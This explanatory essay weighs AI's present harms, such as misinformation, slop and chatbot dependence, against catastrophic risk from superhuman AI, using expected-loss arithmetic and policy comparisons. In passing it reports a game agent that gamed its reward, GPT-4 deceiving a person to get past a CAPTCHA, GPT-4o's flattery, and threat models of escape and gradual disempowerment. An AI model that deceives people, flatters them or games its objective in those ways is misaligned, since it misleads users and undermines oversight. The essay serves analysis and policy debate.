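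In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says the experiments show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Ratings can't show that much, because a participant can rate every harm higher, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them.

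### Bills, grants and front pages

The records of legislatures and foundations can't show what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the extinction statement, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. O'Sullivan objects that it put its strongest obligations on companies that train the largest models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so neither set of protections lasted long. In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed one law on catastrophic risks from the largest models and another on companion chatbots, which suggests that lawmakers can attend to more than one kind of AI risk.

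Britain fits the distraction claim better. At the international AI summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with extreme dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. Yet researchers at the institute, which the government created mainly to study extreme risks, helped to run the large British experiments on political persuasion and on companionship with chatbots, which provide some of the best evidence on present harms.

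Funding for work on present harms didn't stop after the extinction statement either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, 1.33 million dollars over three years, more than all its earlier grants to the group since 2019 combined. That November, ten American foundations announced more than 200 million dollars for work on AI's present harms.

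The two concerns may compete most directly for news coverage, because a front page has only one lead story. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that its technology could kill everyone, Merchant spent the week answering questions about extinction from people who don't usually talk about AI. Merchant thinks the idea is wrong but may still help the movement against big technology companies.

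Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that talking about present harms could also help campaigners who fear superintelligence. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture how the danger would affect their own lives. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The distraction claim is probably true of some institutions, such as the British summit, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

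### A quarter of a year against fifty

Anyone with a fixed budget still has to compare the two. Suppose AI's present harms cost the world 0.5 per cent of its wellbeing every year for fifty years. Everyone might lose a two-hundredth of their wellbeing, for example, or one person in twenty might lose a tenth. The total loss is

50 × 0.005 = 0.25,

a quarter of one year of the whole world's wellbeing. Now suppose that superhuman AI might cause a catastrophe that destroys fifty years of it. The expected losses are equal when the probability *p* of that catastrophe satisfies

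*p* × 50 = 0.25,

which makes *p* 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. If the catastrophe is more likely than that, it is the larger expected loss.

The 0.5 per cent loss from present harms is only an assumption, but the Facebook experiment gives a rough check on it. Leaving the platform improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction responds by as much, and has an average of 7 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.12 points, or about 1.7 per cent. If half of humanity were losing that much, the average loss across everyone would be nearly 0.9 per cent, before adding fraud, fakes or lost skills. But American adults in an election season may not resemble the rest of the world, and AI isn't responsible for all of Facebook's harm. The true figure could be several times higher or lower than 0.5 per cent.

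The probability of catastrophe has two parts:

*p* = chance of arrival by 2076 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe after arrival at which the two expected losses are equal. The arrival figures are two of Davidson's estimates and, in the last row, a rough figure for AGI implied by the expert panel's answers.

| Chance of arrival by 2076 | Present harms cost 0.5% a year | Present harms cost 2% a year |
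|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 21% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. If that figure also applies to superhuman AI, catastrophe is the larger expected loss in every row of the middle column. If present harms amount to 2 per cent a year, catastrophe is the larger loss only for someone who thinks arrival by 2076 is fairly likely. So a person can doubt both that superhuman AI is coming soon and that it would be dangerous, and still find that the expected loss from it exceeds a modest estimate of today's harms.

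Averages also don't show who suffers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that people in rich countries decide to prioritize existential risk while poorer countries bear much of the actual suffering. It cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya endured before language models. The objection is a good reason to give extra weight to harms that fall on people who already have little. But it lowers the priority of preventing catastrophe less than it seems to, because a catastrophe would also kill Kenyans, who have almost no say in how American and Chinese companies build AI.

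### Where the next million dollars does most good

The choice of where to spend more money depends on how much loss the money would prevent, as well as on the size of each problem. With a 50 per cent chance of arrival and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe after it, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × 50 = 1.25 years of the world's wellbeing, five times the loss from present harms. If a programme could remove 1 per cent of present harms, it would save about 22 hours of the world's wellbeing. Spending the same money on reducing the risk from superhuman AI would do better only if it removed more than 0.2 per cent of that risk.

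Researchers can tell whether they have reduced a present harm. When they gave pupils a chatbot that offered hints instead of answers, for example, the loss in later exam marks disappeared. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that failed to happen, so work on superhuman AI has to rely on small failures in current systems. Brookings describes a program trained to collect points in a racing game that learned to go round in circles and never finish. In another test, GPT-4 hired a person to get it past a check meant to keep out machines, and pretended to have poor eyesight. Preventing failures like these is useful now, but the same methods might not work on a system far more capable than the people testing it.

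Money also tends to achieve more on problems that have received little of it. If every doubling of total spending removes the same share of a problem, an extra dollar removes ten times as large a share of a problem that has received a tenth of the money. This is hard to apply because the totals depend on which spending is counted. Platforms have spent billions on spam filters and moderators, which arguably makes present harms much better funded than preparing for superhuman AI. If that spending is excluded, it is far from clear which gets less.

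Counting future generations gives extinction much more weight relative to today's harms only if societies can recover from those harms. They usually can recover from bad technology, but not always from bad institutions. If extinction destroys 1,000 years of wellbeing instead of fifty, a 0.025 per cent chance of it matches a quarter-year loss from present harms. But if a ruined information environment removed 0.5 per cent of each year's wellbeing for 1,000 years, the total loss would be five years, and the break-even probability would return to 0.5 per cent.

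Some philosophers think that people who never exist lose nothing. On that view, a catastrophe would still deprive everyone alive of the rest of their lives, roughly four decades on average. The break-even probability then rises only from 0.5 to about 0.6 per cent, so the comparison doesn't depend on caring about distant generations.

Superhuman AI could also do great good. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe and a 95 per cent chance of raising the world's wellbeing by a tenth for 25 years. The expected loss is 2.5 years and the expected gain is about 2.4, so they nearly cancel. The possible benefits weaken the case for stopping superhuman AI but strengthen the case for making it safe, since a catastrophe would destroy them too. Similarly, chatbots help people who write in a second language, which is a reason not to ban them but doesn't justify tolerating fraud.

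### Probabilities that nobody can score

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of arithmetic in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They note that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of other houses, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so they rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that putting a percentage on such a judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

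In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3 per cent. The break-even probability of 0.5 per cent lies between them. Waiting won't show who was right. If AI hasn't caused human extinction by 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, because they gave that outcome a 99.62 per cent chance and the specialists gave it 97 per cent.

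But a government that won't estimate the probability still has to decide how much to spend on the risk. If it spends nothing, it acts as though the probability were too low to justify any spending. Price (2024) makes a similar argument in *Big bang, low bar*. Risk managers routinely work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. There had been too few launches to settle the matter.

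Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation. This is a persuasive reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't show how much to spend or whether an expensive measure is worthwhile.

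Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. Their objection works against arguments that rely on infinite losses, but the calculation above uses a finite loss of fifty years. Price adds that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

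Richards and colleagues also point out that societies spend relatively little on asteroids, which could certainly cause extinction. Yet in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether the impact would change the asteroid's course, in a mission that cost about 325 million dollars. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. A probability of 0.5 per cent is 5,000 times as high, which suggests that AI deserves more attention than asteroids get.

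Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* raises a subtler problem with these estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and for each step you think the chance is either 10 or 90 per cent but can't tell which. Your average for each step is 50 per cent, and if your uncertainties are independent, your average for all three is 12.5 per cent. But there is an even chance that at least two steps have the low value, which would put the true risk below 1 per cent. A few very dangerous possibilities pull the average up. In Bates's own model, the best estimate is about 1.6 per cent, and the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

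A decision that has to be made now should still use the average, because the very dangerous possibilities are the reason to take precautions. Bates's point matters more if research could reveal which steps are likely. Spending a little on that research would then be better than either ignoring the risk or spending heavily because of the average. Bates's point also supports the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, which do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. More burdensome measures, such as long delays or outright bans, can't be defended on that basis, so people who propose or oppose them have to judge the odds.

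### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that present harms and catastrophe, which the arithmetic so far treats as separate, may be connected. Most writers on existential risk, including Ord, imagine a decisive event in which a superintelligent machine suddenly destroys humanity or its prospects. She contrasts this with an accumulative route, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost trust build up until they pass a critical threshold. Society could then collapse from a shock it would have survived when healthy.

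If present harms also raise the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, the expected loss from them rises by 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 years, which doubles the total. But it is hard to show that these harms accumulate. If they reduce a society's capacity to cope with crises by 1 per cent a year, it will have lost about 40 per cent of that capacity by 2076. If courts, filters and schools restore 1 per cent a year, it will have lost almost nothing. Some repair is under way, since search engines have kept most slop away from readers and juries have begun to punish harmful design. The hypothesis that harms accumulate would be easier to test if its supporters named a threshold and a way to measure how close a society is to it.

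In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a sudden takeover or a collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, while a state funded by oil can neglect them. If AI did nearly all the work, states and companies would need people less. With less economic power, people would find it harder to change the laws, and culture made mostly by machines might stop reflecting what people care about. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it, since a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced its staff with AI.

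Even if nobody needed their labour, people might keep their influence by owning companies and electing governments. No country has tried to remain democratic without needing its people's work. Pensioners keep their influence this way today, but they live in societies that still rely on workers, and many of them rely on those workers' votes and sympathy.

The argument still depends on a forecast. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require AI that can replace people in most of the economy, and researchers' median dates for that are 2098 or later. Replacing people in a large share of jobs might be enough to start the process, and that could happen decades earlier. Slop and attention capture can worsen the process but couldn't cause it on their own.

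### Could a misinformed public govern advanced AI?

Some sceptics argue that repairing public knowledge is itself preparation for superhuman AI. If so, it should make dangerous AI easier to catch in time. Richards and colleagues expect visible checkpoints on the way to catastrophe, such as fully automated supply chains or autonomous weapons of mass destruction, at which people could intervene. To do so, someone would have to notice the checkpoint, persuade others that the evidence was real and get a government to act. Damage to public information could make each of these steps harder.

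If an employee leaked a recording of executives discussing a dangerous model, the company could claim that the recording was AI-generated. A company whose assistant advises voters would also have an interest in how those voters think about regulating AI. And if fewer people visit news sites, fewer reporters will be available to investigate the company.

Losing reporters seems to weaken oversight, though the effect is modest. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in 2020 that American local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their long-term borrowing after a local newspaper closed, apparently because lenders expected less scrutiny of how officials spent the money. On a debt of $100 million, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year.

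Other evidence suggests that better information wouldn't be enough. Governments had reliable evidence of climate change long before chatbots existed, but they have still acted slowly because acting was expensive and other countries might not follow. Efforts to govern superhuman AI would face both obstacles. A healthier information environment would probably help societies deal with superhuman AI, but only slowly and indirectly, so someone who expects it within five years couldn't rely on that remedy.

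### Audits, incident reports and open models

Some policies help with both concerns. Outside auditors who can inspect a company's records could measure how its feed affects teenagers and check whether its models deceive testers. The European Union already makes very large platforms pay for independent yearly audits of the risks they create. METR had no such legal backing at Anthropic, which cooperated voluntarily. Child psychologists and AI researchers would run different tests, but both need the same powers to demand data and publish what they find.

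Incident reporting can also help with both present harms and the risks of superhuman AI. California's law on the largest models requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. From July 2027, its law on companion chatbots will require operators to send figures on suicidal users to a different office. The two kinds of incident can have the same cause. For example, the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update was bad for users and was also a small case of a system pursuing the wrong goal. Investigators who see only one kind of report might miss such connections.

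Research on present harms and future dangers can also overlap. Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction risk a priority, accept that work on detecting manipulation by AI would help in the short term. Brookings says that fixing the misaligned goals of today's models may provide clues about future dangers.

Other policies do little for one of the two concerns. ControlAI's proposed British bill would ban work on superintelligence and regulate anything likely to contribute to it, with penalties of up to life in prison. Robbins thinks the bill is so broad that it could arguably cover the graphics card in a games console. Yet it would do little to stop someone from flooding the web with text from an existing model. Labels on AI-made videos would not make superhuman AI safer. Bills like these compete for legislators' time even if their aims don't conflict.

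Open release, in which a company lets anyone download and run its model, creates a more direct conflict. Restricting it may be meant to prevent a dangerous AI from escaping human control, but Richards and colleagues warn that doing so could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Independent researchers can study an open model without its maker's permission, and a small company or public library can use it without depending on a large company. Keeping power spread out also matters to people who worry about gradual disempowerment.

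But a company can't recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. That is a serious problem if the model can help someone build a weapon, and it also benefits fraudsters and propagandists. Some people who care mainly about present harms therefore have reason to join those who fear superhuman AI in supporting limits on open models. Others, who fear corporate power more than fakery, have reason to oppose such limits. A sensible compromise would restrict only models that fail tests for specific dangers. This would leave most small models open, along with most of the tools for making slop.
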